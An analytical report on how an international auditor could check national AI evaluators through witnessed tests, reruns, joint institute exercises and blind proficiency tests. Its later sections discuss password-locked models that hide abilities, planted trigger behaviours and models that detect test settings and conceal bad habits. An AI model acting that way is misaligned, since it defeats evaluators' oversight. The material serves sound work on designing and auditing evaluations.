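In a witnessed test, the international auditor watches the national evaluator carry out an evaluation. The auditor can see what the staff might leave out of their records, such as which options they considered and dropped, and who talked them out of an objection.

In a witnessed test, the auditor only watches, because an auditor who fixed a prompt or suggested a better tool would end up judging its own work. Witnessing differs from several similar checks. In an inspection, the auditor examines the evaluator's premises, equipment and records, whether or not a test is under way. In a rerun, the auditor or another evaluator repeats the test on the same version of the model. In joint testing, several evaluators share the work and the result, as AISI and other institutes did in their 2025 exercise on agents.

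### How accreditors watch

Accreditation bodies, which judge laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, have their own standard, which covers competence, consistency and impartiality, according to the American accreditor ANAB's page *ISO/IEC 17011*. The 2004 edition, as quoted in the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon's entry *Witnessing*, defined witnessing as observing a laboratory, inspector or certifier do the work it is accredited for. That edition also required accreditors to watch a representative sample of services and staff. Accreditors combine this with a review of files, according to IAS (2021), another accreditor. Files cover many jobs in little detail, so watching a few jobs closely complements them.

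Accreditors also look at whom an organisation sends. *The Witnessing of CAB Audits by an Accreditation Body* (2011), guidance from the international Accreditation Auditing Practices Group, singles out whether a certifier assigns competent teams to its audits. An AI evaluator might employ an excellent biologist but have someone else run the virology test. An observer would soon notice this even though it would not show on a staff list.

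The IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) sets mandatory witnessing rules for accreditors of bodies that certify how companies manage things like quality. UKAS, Britain's accreditor, sorts industries into clusters and spreads its visits over five years under its *Technical Policy Statement for the Implementation of IAF MD 17*. An AI auditor could use similar clusters, because a team that tests hacking well may be poor at testing biology. It would need a period much shorter than five years, because an AI test can become obsolete within a year.

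The drilling glossary also has a narrower definition, from rules for offshore platforms, in which a surveyor attends a test to verify that it follows an agreed procedure. That works if everyone accepts the procedure, but in AI testing the procedure is often the weakest part.

### Breast implants and joint assessments

In European medicine, officials from several countries watch one another's authorities at work because of the Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) scandal. From 2001, the French company made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical-grade silicone. It sold hundreds of thousands of them before France ordered a recall in 2010.

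In the EU, riskier medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess products. PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Invoices for the silicone might have revealed the fraud. PIP's founder admitted that he had told staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

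The EU responded by changing how both notified bodies and manufacturers were checked. From 2013, whenever a national authority assessed a notified body, officials from two other member states and the European Commission had to take part, including in the site visit. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 kept the joint assessments, normally with three outside experts, and made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years. It also required national authorities to watch notified bodies' staff assess a manufacturer, which accreditors call witnessing.

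The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from nearly 80 in 2012 to about 60 in 2017. The joint assessments probably contributed, but written requirements became stricter over the same period and some bodies may have left for commercial reasons. The drop also doesn't prove that the remaining certifiers do better work.

A joint assessment is a closer model for AI than ordinary accreditation, because foreign officials accompany a public authority while it does its job. The outside experts give their own opinion, and the national authority must consider the resulting recommendation. EU states accepted this under a common body of law, but no treaty obliges a government to let foreigners watch its AI tests.

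### Watching the test with forty servers

An international auditor who wants to watch a test like the one with forty practice servers should choose it as late as possible from a full list of planned evaluations. If the national evaluator chooses, it will naturally offer its best team and an uncontroversial model. The auditor's choice will still be limited, because the date depends on when the developer hands over the model, and observers may be unable to attend classified tests at all.

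Choosing at random which tests to watch is of limited help. If the evaluator tests twelve models a year and tests two of them too leniently, an auditor who watches three at random has a 45% chance of choosing at least one of the two. Watching six raises the chance to 77%. The chance of seeing the lenient testing is lower still, because an evaluator with a week's notice can run the chosen test properly.

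The observer should arrive before the staff have settled the test plan, while they are still debating choices such as whether to make two or three attempts per server. If they settle on two, the file will record that number and a reason. An observer who was present will have heard whether they chose it because of a real attacker's likely behaviour, the computing budget, or a remark that the developer complained last time.

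The observer should also watch elicitation closely. When the staff first connect the model to its tools and try it on a few servers, it will probably do badly. A good team reads the transcripts, finds the problem (a tool that is timing out, for example), fixes it and tries again, while a weak or unwilling team accepts the low score. The observer should note how long the staff spend improving the setup and what makes them stop.

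Once the automated runs begin, an observer has almost nothing to see. Three attempts at each of forty servers makes 120 runs. If each took an hour, watching them one at a time would take three working weeks, and the observer would learn little that they couldn't learn from the logs. It is more useful for the observer to copy the logs as the runs finish, so that nobody can leave out embarrassing runs later.

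An observer also needs to be present for grading. Suppose the threshold is eight servers, and the model returned the secret text from exactly eight. On one of them, it found the text in a backup file that the staff had left readable by mistake. One tester says this doesn't count, because the model never exploited the flaw they had built in. Another says it does, because real companies leave backups readable and real attackers read them. Both arguments are reasonable, and the verdict depends on which one the staff accept. The observer should record whether they settled the dispute with a rule written beforehand or with an argument they came up with after seeing the total. By grading twenty transcripts before seeing the staff's grades, the observer could also learn whether such disputes all end the same way.

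Finally, the staff use the count to reach a verdict. The observer would want to attend the meeting that approves the report and the call in which the developer comments on the draft. During that call, the head of the team might complain about having had the model for only four days, which would otherwise go unrecorded. The observer can still miss political pressure, since a minister's aide who wants a softer report can phone after the observer has left.

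The observer's notes should cover what the evaluator's own file tends to omit: the options people rejected, who objected, who changed their mind and after what, and any meeting the observer asked to attend and couldn't. Both sides could correct factual mistakes in the notes. It is better for the observer to save questions until after the verdict, because they can change the evaluation. If the observer asks why there are only two attempts, the evaluator may add a third, and the auditor will have watched a better evaluation than the one the country would have run.

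### Performing for the observer

PIP followed the rules only when its certifier visited, and an AI evaluator could do the same. In the earlier example with the 20% threshold, the staff might allow ten attempts per server while an observer is present, and the model would score about 57% and fail. When no observer is there, they might allow two attempts, and the same model would score about 15% and pass.

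An auditor can't tell from watching a test whether the evaluator works as thoroughly when unobserved. The auditor has to compare the witnessed evaluation with the files of unwitnessed ones, looking at the number of attempts, the token budget and the share of failed transcripts that somebody opened. If all three are lower in the unwitnessed evaluations, the evaluator should explain why. It might have borrowed staff and money for the witnessed one, which would also be useful to know.

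A witnessed test is best read as an upper limit on the evaluator's usual quality. A good performance shows that the team has the skill to test properly, so if its unwitnessed tests are weak, there must be some other cause, such as a shortage of money or pressure to pass the model. A team that does badly even with an auditor watching probably doesn't know how to do better.

An honest evaluator with a weak protocol is in some ways a worse problem. Its manual allows only one attempt per server. The staff follow the manual whether or not anyone is watching, and the model scores about 8% and passes. An observer who had only the surveyor's narrower job of checking that the test follows the agreed procedure would find no fault. The certificate would then carry the extra authority of a witnessed test, although the observer had not made the test able to detect anything more.

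To catch this, the observer must know enough to criticise the protocol and be allowed to do so. They can start by asking the staff why they allow only one attempt. A tester who explains that this attacker's first failure would set off an alarm has thought about the choice, unlike one who only cites the manual. But a tester can also defend a poor choice fluently, and at some point the only convincing check is to give the model more attempts.

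### Observers who stay

An evaluator can behave well more easily for a week than for a year, which is an argument for leaving an observer in place. No national evaluator has a resident international observer. The closest examples in AI are the outside assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. They check companies rather than governments, but their arrangements show what happens when the organization being observed sets the terms.

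Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that an embedded assessor, by contrast, can watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its employees.

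Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This was a real change from METR's older terms, which let Anthropic block a review entirely. Those terms still applied to the METR review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published five days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic asked for no redactions to that review, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may be careful without being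 asked.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these arrangements with a METR project at Anthropic that began in August, before the October announcement. The staffing details for that project come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

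| Assessor and company | Size and length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Internal data, a private risk report, about fifteen staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, some staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
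| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and any international auditor should do the same. Transluce's full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

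OpenAI's rules on conversations are the most restrictive part. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If assessors are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

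These rules would remove much of the reason for placing an observer inside a national evaluator. Suppose a junior tester informally tells the observer that a minister's office asked for a gentler summary. Under OpenAI's rule, the auditor could publish this only if the government confirmed it or the auditor found other proof.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

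METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Rounding 1.97 down to "not yet 2" is defensible and convenient for the company, as is a server team's choice of two attempts instead of three.

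This is good evidence for deep access but weaker evidence for constant presence. METR caught the discrepancy by comparing two documents, which a visitor given both could have done in an afternoon. An earlier review by METR (2026), done without embedding anyone at Anthropic, had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. In the later project, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

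The longer stay probably mattered more for METR's own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The internal data therefore seem to have changed some of the team's views. Outsiders can't check whether that change was justified, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR discloses this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and says the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Despite working at METR, Cotra (2026) had to discuss the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* without seeing the redacted evidence.

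### Friendship and cost

Observers who stay at a company for months make friends with its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation's need for good relations with companies shaped its procedure.

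Gyges wrote in September, and METR's willingness to criticise the August report is evidence against the idea that METR can't be a check at all. The point about authority still stands, and a government could also send an international observer home after an unwelcome report unless a treaty prevented it. An auditor could reduce the social problem by replacing its resident observers every six months or so, but it would lose people just as they learned how the place works.

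Residence is also expensive. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, two residents at each of ten national evaluators would cost $7 million a year. Sending a team of three to each evaluator for two one-week visits a year would take 60 person-weeks, or about $400,000 before travel. The residents would also take twenty people from a worldwide pool of a few hundred.

Brundage and colleagues suggest combining thorough periodic assessments of AI companies with extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. An auditor of national testing could do something similar by skipping the parts of an evaluation where little happens. An observer who attended only the planning, the grading disputes and the final decision would spend about three days on each evaluation, and could cover all twelve of a country's evaluations in 36 working days. The evaluator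 would then have no unwatched evaluations to skimp on, although its staff could still settle the important questions before the observer arrived.

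## Repeating tests on sampled models

An auditor can check the work a country really did by waiting for the evaluator's report and then repeating the evaluation on the same version of the model. This works because the evaluator can't improve a test it has already reported, whereas it can prepare for an observer. Repeating the test also gives the auditor a score to compare with the evaluator's, which is harder to dispute than an opinion about methods.

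### Three designs

The simplest rerun repeats the evaluator's protocol, with the same servers, prompts, tools, number of attempts and token budget. The auditor should get the same result, apart from chance variation. If a team has filed only the lowest of several scores for a model that averages 22%, a single rerun would fail that model against the 20% threshold about 69% of the time. This rerun can also expose a broken tool, a miscounted total, or a developer that gave the evaluator a different version of the model.

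Repeating a test with the same protocol can't expose weaknesses in that protocol, because the auditor would repeat them. To find them, the auditor has to apply a stronger protocol, with more attempts, better tools or a larger budget.

Repeating a test with a stronger protocol doesn't show whether the evaluator reported the original test honestly. It can also be unfair to the evaluator, because an auditor who arrives six months later has newer tools and may already know from the public what the model can do. The auditor should hold the evaluator only to methods available at the time. Where computing is cheap, it makes sense to repeat the original protocol and then strengthen it, so that each difference in results has fewer possible explanations.

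Rerunning a test on a sampled model produces two scores, but the auditor can't tell whether either is correct because nobody knows the model's true ability. A blind proficiency test is the only design that lets the auditor check a result against a known answer, because it uses a model whose properties only the auditor knows.

| Design | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same protocol | Runs left out of the file, faulty tools, miscounting, a different model version | A protocol too weak to find the danger |
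| Stronger protocol | Too little elicitation, whatever the cause | Dishonest reporting of the original test |
| Blind test model | Failure to find a danger that is there, or a false alarm about one that isn't | Favour towards particular companies, unless the model seems to come from one of them |

Repeating a protocol takes good records. The international network of institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, which include most hacking tests, but NAAIMES says many of the same practices apply to them.

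Repeating a test from perfect records still won't produce an identical run. Models generate words partly at random, and NAAIMES warns that some variation remains even when testers set the randomness setting to zero. Different companies can also serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save memory. An auditor who uses a different cloud company from the original testers may therefore be testing a slightly worse version of the model.

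Test conditions also change. AISI has restricted internet access in its hacking evaluations since its agents acted against real people, so rerunning an evaluation from last spring today might give a lower score for a reason unrelated to the original testers. The auditor also needs permission to access the model, which even established institutes can't count on. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

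A stronger protocol also needs new test material. If the auditor adjusts the prompts until the model does well on the forty servers, the final score on those servers will overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the reported result. That would leave eight to twelve servers, too few to support a firm conclusion, so the auditor would have to build more.

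### How many models to rerun

Suppose a country evaluates twelve models in a year and assesses three of them leniently, and the auditor repeats the tests on four models chosen at random. There are 495 ways to choose four models from twelve, and 126 of them include none of the three leniently assessed models. The chance of choosing at least one is therefore 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. If the country assessed only one model leniently, the chance of choosing it is 4/12, or 33%. Repeating the tests on seven models instead of four would raise these chances to about 95% and 58%.

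Rerunning a lenient assessment may not reveal the leniency. If each rerun has an even chance of revealing it, the 75% chance of drawing a lenient assessment becomes about a 43% chance of detecting one.

The auditor can do better by sampling more heavily from the models it suspects were assessed leniently. Say four of the twelve models are domestic and all three lenient assessments are among them. Any two domestic models the auditor picks will include at least one of the three, whereas four models picked from all twelve might include none. The auditor can use its other two reruns on foreign models, to see whether the evaluator treated them differently. It should still choose at random within each group, and announce each model's chance of being picked but not which models it has picked, as the backcheckers in Gujarat did.

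Frontier models are few enough that the auditor may not need to sample. AISI reported an average cost of $10 per run for its hacking tasks. At that rate, ten attempts at each of forty servers would cost $4,000 per model, or $48,000 for all twelve models. Staff would cost more. If each rerun took two people three weeks, all twelve reruns would take 72 person-weeks, or about $485,000 at IFP's figure for a technical employee. An international body could afford this, but it would also have to find the staff.

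Countries test many of the same models. If ten evaluators had each tested the same versions of the same twelve models, the auditor could run one strong protocol on each model and compare the results with 120 national evaluations. The auditor would still need separate reruns to check whether each country followed its own protocol.

Repeating tests on every model makes most sense when the tests are automated. A human uplift test needs new volunteers and perhaps months of laboratory time, so an auditor might repeat one a year and check the others from their records. If the auditor has to leave out some automated reruns as well, a score far below the threshold is a poor reason to skip a model, because the low score may come from a weak protocol.

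Testing everything also produces more false alarms. If the auditor treats any gap of about two standard errors or more as suspicious, each honest evaluation has a 5% chance of being flagged. Over twelve reruns, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. Requiring three standard errors cuts that chance to about 3%, but the auditor will then miss some real problems.

### When two scores differ

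The evaluator reports that a model broke into 5 of 40 servers, and the auditor's rerun gets 10 of 40. The scores are 12.5% and 25%, on opposite sides of the 20% threshold, which looks damning. To see how much chance could explain, the auditor divides the gap by its standard error:

Standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of results. The standard error is about 8.6 percentage points, so the 12.5-point gap is only about 1.45 standard errors. Two honest teams testing the same model in the same way would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

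If one side has 25 successes out of 200 and the other has 50 out of 200, the rates are still 12.5% and 25%, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, and the gap is about 3.24 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 850 comparisons. Each side would need about 150 results to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12.5% and 25% at the usual threshold of two standard errors.

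All this assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful if the 200 results are five attempts at each of forty servers. If a model always gets the same result on a given server, the extra attempts add nothing, and the gap is still 1.45 standard errors. If the results on each server have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors. Testing on new servers therefore provides more information than repeating attempts on old ones.

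When both teams use the same servers, the auditor can also compare the results server by server. Suppose the auditor succeeds on ten servers and the evaluator on five. If the auditor's ten include all five of the evaluator's, the runs disagree on five servers, and the auditor's run did better on every one. Chance would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, about one time in sixteen. If the ten include none of the evaluator's five, the runs disagree on fifteen servers, with the auditor's run doing better on ten and the evaluator's on five. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The first case is much better evidence of a real difference, even though the totals are the same in both.

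Even a gap of 3.24 standard errors doesn't show which score is right, and the higher one isn't automatically more accurate. The evaluator may have overlooked a broken tool, or the auditor's servers may have leaked the secret text through a flaw in the test software. One of them may also have tested a newer version of the model.

The auditor can narrow down the cause of a score gap by running the evaluator's test code through its own connection to the model and asking the evaluator to run the auditor's code through the evaluator's connection. If the same code scores higher on both connections, the protocol caused the gap. If the same connection produces higher scores with both sets of code, the two teams probably had different versions of the model, or one had a badly served copy. Reading the transcripts should then show whether the extra successes were real.

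None of this shows why a protocol is weak. To find out, the auditor would have to check records, conduct interviews and compare the case with how the evaluator treated other developers.

There is no agreed rule on how large a gap should count against an evaluator, since the NAAIMES guidance does not cover how to interpret results. The auditor and the evaluator should agree on one before the rerun, when neither knows whom it will favour.

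### Joint tests by national institutes

No institute seems to have formally rerun another's pre-deployment evaluation to audit it. The closest evidence comes from three joint tests by the network of institutes, which aimed to improve methods and did not grade anyone.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose easy public tests on purpose, because they wanted to learn about the process. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network then called itself, published the scores:

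| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Method on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

(An F1 score combines how much of the right answer a model gives with how much of what it gives is right.)

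On the mathematics test, the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to token limits and to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the correction, the two scores were almost equal.

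The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The Americans had spent extra time on their prompts, and the model scored 9.4 points higher in their test than in the British one. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging would not have closed the gap. If a pass had required a score below 80, the model would have passed on the British and Singaporean results and failed on the American one.

These three capable teams disagreed even though they were running simple tests on a model anyone could download, met weekly and had no obvious reason to favour Meta. A six-point gap between two governments' results would therefore not by itself be evidence of misconduct. Sharing code settled one dispute completely, which is encouraging, although a government under audit may be less willing to share.

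The American institute also ran a third test alone, in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. That led to a second joint exercise in 2025, on whether safeguards hold up in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

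Singapore ran the tests for everybody, so most results were not independently repeated, but Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. The disagreement between graders was more useful. Another AI model judged each response, then people did, and they disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed because the tested model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge treated the warning as sufficient.

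An evaluator who reruns a test can easily use the same AI judge as the first evaluator. Their grades would then agree, but both sets of grades would be too lenient. An auditor who repeats a protocol should therefore have people regrade a sample of the responses.

The same nine participants held a third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led one part, which tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak private information. The models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two other models acted as judges. One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%, mostly by being more lenient. Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because a judge has to follow a long series of actions. Sometimes an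 agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted that as a failure, while some of the AI judges let it pass.

Britain led the other part, which tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, which the report calls E and F, on 119 tasks from two public collections, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time. Most changes, such as using new prompts or removing a tool, had no clear effect on the success rate. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised it, unlike in AISI's later tests of stronger models.

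Faults in the test environment were more worrying. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of the failed attempts by Model E and 40% of those by Model F. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An auditor who repeated this test exactly would have repeated the mistake, got a similar score and confirmed the original result.

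Repeated attempts were informative for about half of the 79 tasks in the exercise's larger collection, because Model F solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. But the uncertainty in the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts.

In the report's statistical results, turning up the randomness setting hurt Model E and did not affect Model F, but the opposite appears in the summary of key findings. A careful auditor would catch this error.

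This seems to be the network's latest joint test. AISI's account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul describes new guidance and plans for more, particularly on agents, but no new joint test. Britain and Canada have since agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises. Most of the models in the three exercises were open, so every institute could get the same version of them, though the third also included closed models. The exercises don't show how well two governments would agree about an unreleased model that each could access only through the developer's servers.

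### How the OPCW tests chemical laboratories

In other fields, laboratories prove their skill through proficiency tests. An organiser sends out samples whose contents it knows and checks each laboratory's report against them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, runs one of the most demanding schemes. Its inspectors send samples to designated laboratories around the world, and an error could lead to a government being wrongly accused or cleared of using nerve gas.

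OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory must be accredited, usually to ISO/IEC 17025, and pass regular proficiency tests. The proficiency tests are the more important requirement for AI, because a laboratory can follow every record-keeping rule and still miss a chemical.

The laboratories have to work out which of an enormous number of relevant chemicals are in the samples, without a list of suspected ones. The OPCW's original criteria gave them 15 days after the samples arrived and called for at least two different techniques to identify each chemical. In the 48th test, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California received six samples, three of them hand sanitiser, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

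To keep its designation, a laboratory must normally take a test at least once a calendar year. Its three most recent consecutive tests must have earned three As, or two As and a B (OPCW, 2024). A laboratory that falls short may be suspended or lose its designation. In practice, a laboratory can miss only one planted chemical in three tests, according to slides by Atas.

That rule is very strict. Suppose each test contains seven chemicals, and a laboratory has a 95% chance of finding each one. It would miss at most one of the 21 chemicals across three tests only about 72% of the time. A laboratory with an 80% chance of finding each chemical would meet the rule about 6% of the time.

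Good laboratories sometimes miss planted chemicals. In the 52nd test, fourteen laboratories properly identified all seven, five identified six, three identified five and two identified fewer than half (OPCW, 2023). In the previous test, ten laboratories identified every planted chemical, one didn't send its report in time, and participants reported seven chemicals that weren't there (OPCW, 2022).

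An AI audit would miss false positives like those if the auditor gave evaluators only dangerous models. A team could then get full marks by declaring every model dangerous, so some of the test models should be harmless.

The OPCW also divides the work. For the 50th test, its own laboratory prepared the samples and a French laboratory evaluated the results from participants in 18 countries (OPCW, 2022). Laboratories that help can receive an A for that round as a reward for giving up the chance to take the test. An AI auditor would need a similar incentive, because an institute that helps build a test model can't be tested on it.

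Laboratories taking OPCW tests don't know what is in the samples, but they do know they are being tested. Livermore takes a test every October and can have its best chemists ready. A good grade therefore shows what a laboratory can do when it tries, but is weaker evidence of how well it does routine work. A test that looked like routine work would be better evidence of that. AI evaluators may be easier to surprise with such a test because they already receive new models from developers.

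### Building a model with known properties

Nobody can know a model's abilities as exactly as a chemist knows the contents of a sample they have weighed out, but an auditor could get close in several ways.

An auditor can give the evaluator a model with a hidden ability. Researchers have trained models to perform badly on some kind of task unless the prompt contains a password. The auditor knows the password and so knows at least how well the model can do, while the evaluator has to discover that the model is stronger than it looks. This tests elicitation directly, although an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that evaluators miss for ordinary reasons. An evaluator that can retrain the model may find the ability quickly, while one that can only send prompts may have no real chance, so the auditor should account for the evaluator's access when judging its skill.

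The auditor could also plant a harmful behavior in a test model, such as inserting a security flaw into code whenever the prompt mentions a certain company. Researchers have built models with such hidden triggers, and in some experiments one team has planted a behavior and others have searched for it, with mixed success. Missing a very obscure trigger would not make an evaluator incompetent, so the auditor should try each test model on several respected teams and drop any behavior that none of them can find.

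A third way is to measure an existing model, unaltered, far more thoroughly than any evaluator would. Suppose the auditor gives a model 200 attempts at each of forty servers and finds that it breaks into each of twenty servers on about 10% of attempts and never breaks into the other twenty. An evaluator that uses those servers and allows ten attempts at each should expect the model to break into about thirteen, well above the threshold of eight. One that allows a single attempt should expect about two, so the auditor could easily tell the results apart. This method avoids artificial locks, but it gives a precise prediction only if the evaluator uses the auditor's servers.

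The auditor would need to pair each test model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the hidden ability or habit, to catch evaluators who raise false alarms. The auditor would also need more than three pairs to reliably tell a weak evaluator from a good one. A weak evaluator with a 50% chance of spotting each planted danger would spot all three about 12% of the time, while a good one with an 80% chance would do so only about half the time.

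### Keeping the test secret

Testers who work with the newest models all year would soon recognize an old open model under a new name. Its knowledge would stop too early, its style would be familiar, and it would fail at things that every new model can do. A frontier developer would probably have to supply a convincing test model by altering a model the evaluator was already expecting. Evaluators are used to receiving more than one version of a model, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, so an extra one need not seem suspicious.

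A developer that supplies an altered model would know about the test and could warn the evaluator, and the evaluator's closest partner might be the most likely to do so. The auditor could ask several developers for altered versions and use only one. It would also have to replace each test model after use, because testers talk to one another and a flaw they already know about is useless for testing them.

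If a test model recognises the evaluator's setting and hides its bad habit there, the evaluator may fail through no fault of its own. The same cues can mislead both the evaluator and an auditor who reruns the test, and they can be very ordinary. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AISI work in which the score for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's prompt was a question. An auditor who runs a stronger protocol should therefore vary the wording and the setting as well as the number of attempts.

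A secret test could also trigger a real emergency response. Testers who discover that a new model can plan a nerve-gas attack will rightly warn a minister, who may then call the developer or the press. Before the test, the auditor could give one trusted official a sealed description of the model, to be opened immediately on receiving such a warning. Governments would have to agree in advance that tests could come at any time, and limit them to one or two a year because each would take weeks of scarce staff time.

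Even so few checks might change how an evaluator behaves. If it knows that one of its next thirteen models will be used to check its work, but not which one, it has a reason to test all thirteen properly.

With enough cooperation, the auditor could also test for favouritism. It would alter one model to make two versions that were equally dangerous but different enough in style to seem unrelated, then submit one to the evaluator through a domestic company and the other through a foreign one. If the evaluator gave the domestic version two attempts per server and the foreign version three, lack of skill would not easily explain the difference. A difference in one pair might still be an accident, but testing several pairs would require rival companies in different countries to keep the test secret.

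## Secrecy and the auditor's access

A blind proficiency test works only if the auditor can keep a secret from the evaluator. Most other checks require the evaluator to share its own secrets with the auditor, and often the developer's as well. A government can give the same reason for refusing to share them whether it is protecting dangerous information or hiding a weak test.

### What each check needs to see

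A government can open its testing to an auditor by degrees. Each step lets the auditor check more, but a leak could also do more damage:

| What the auditor sees | What the auditor can check | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | That a test took place, and its verdict | Little, if the developer has fixed the weaknesses it mentions |
| Full report | Number of attempts, token budget, threshold | Show attackers what the model can do, and developers how to score just below the threshold |
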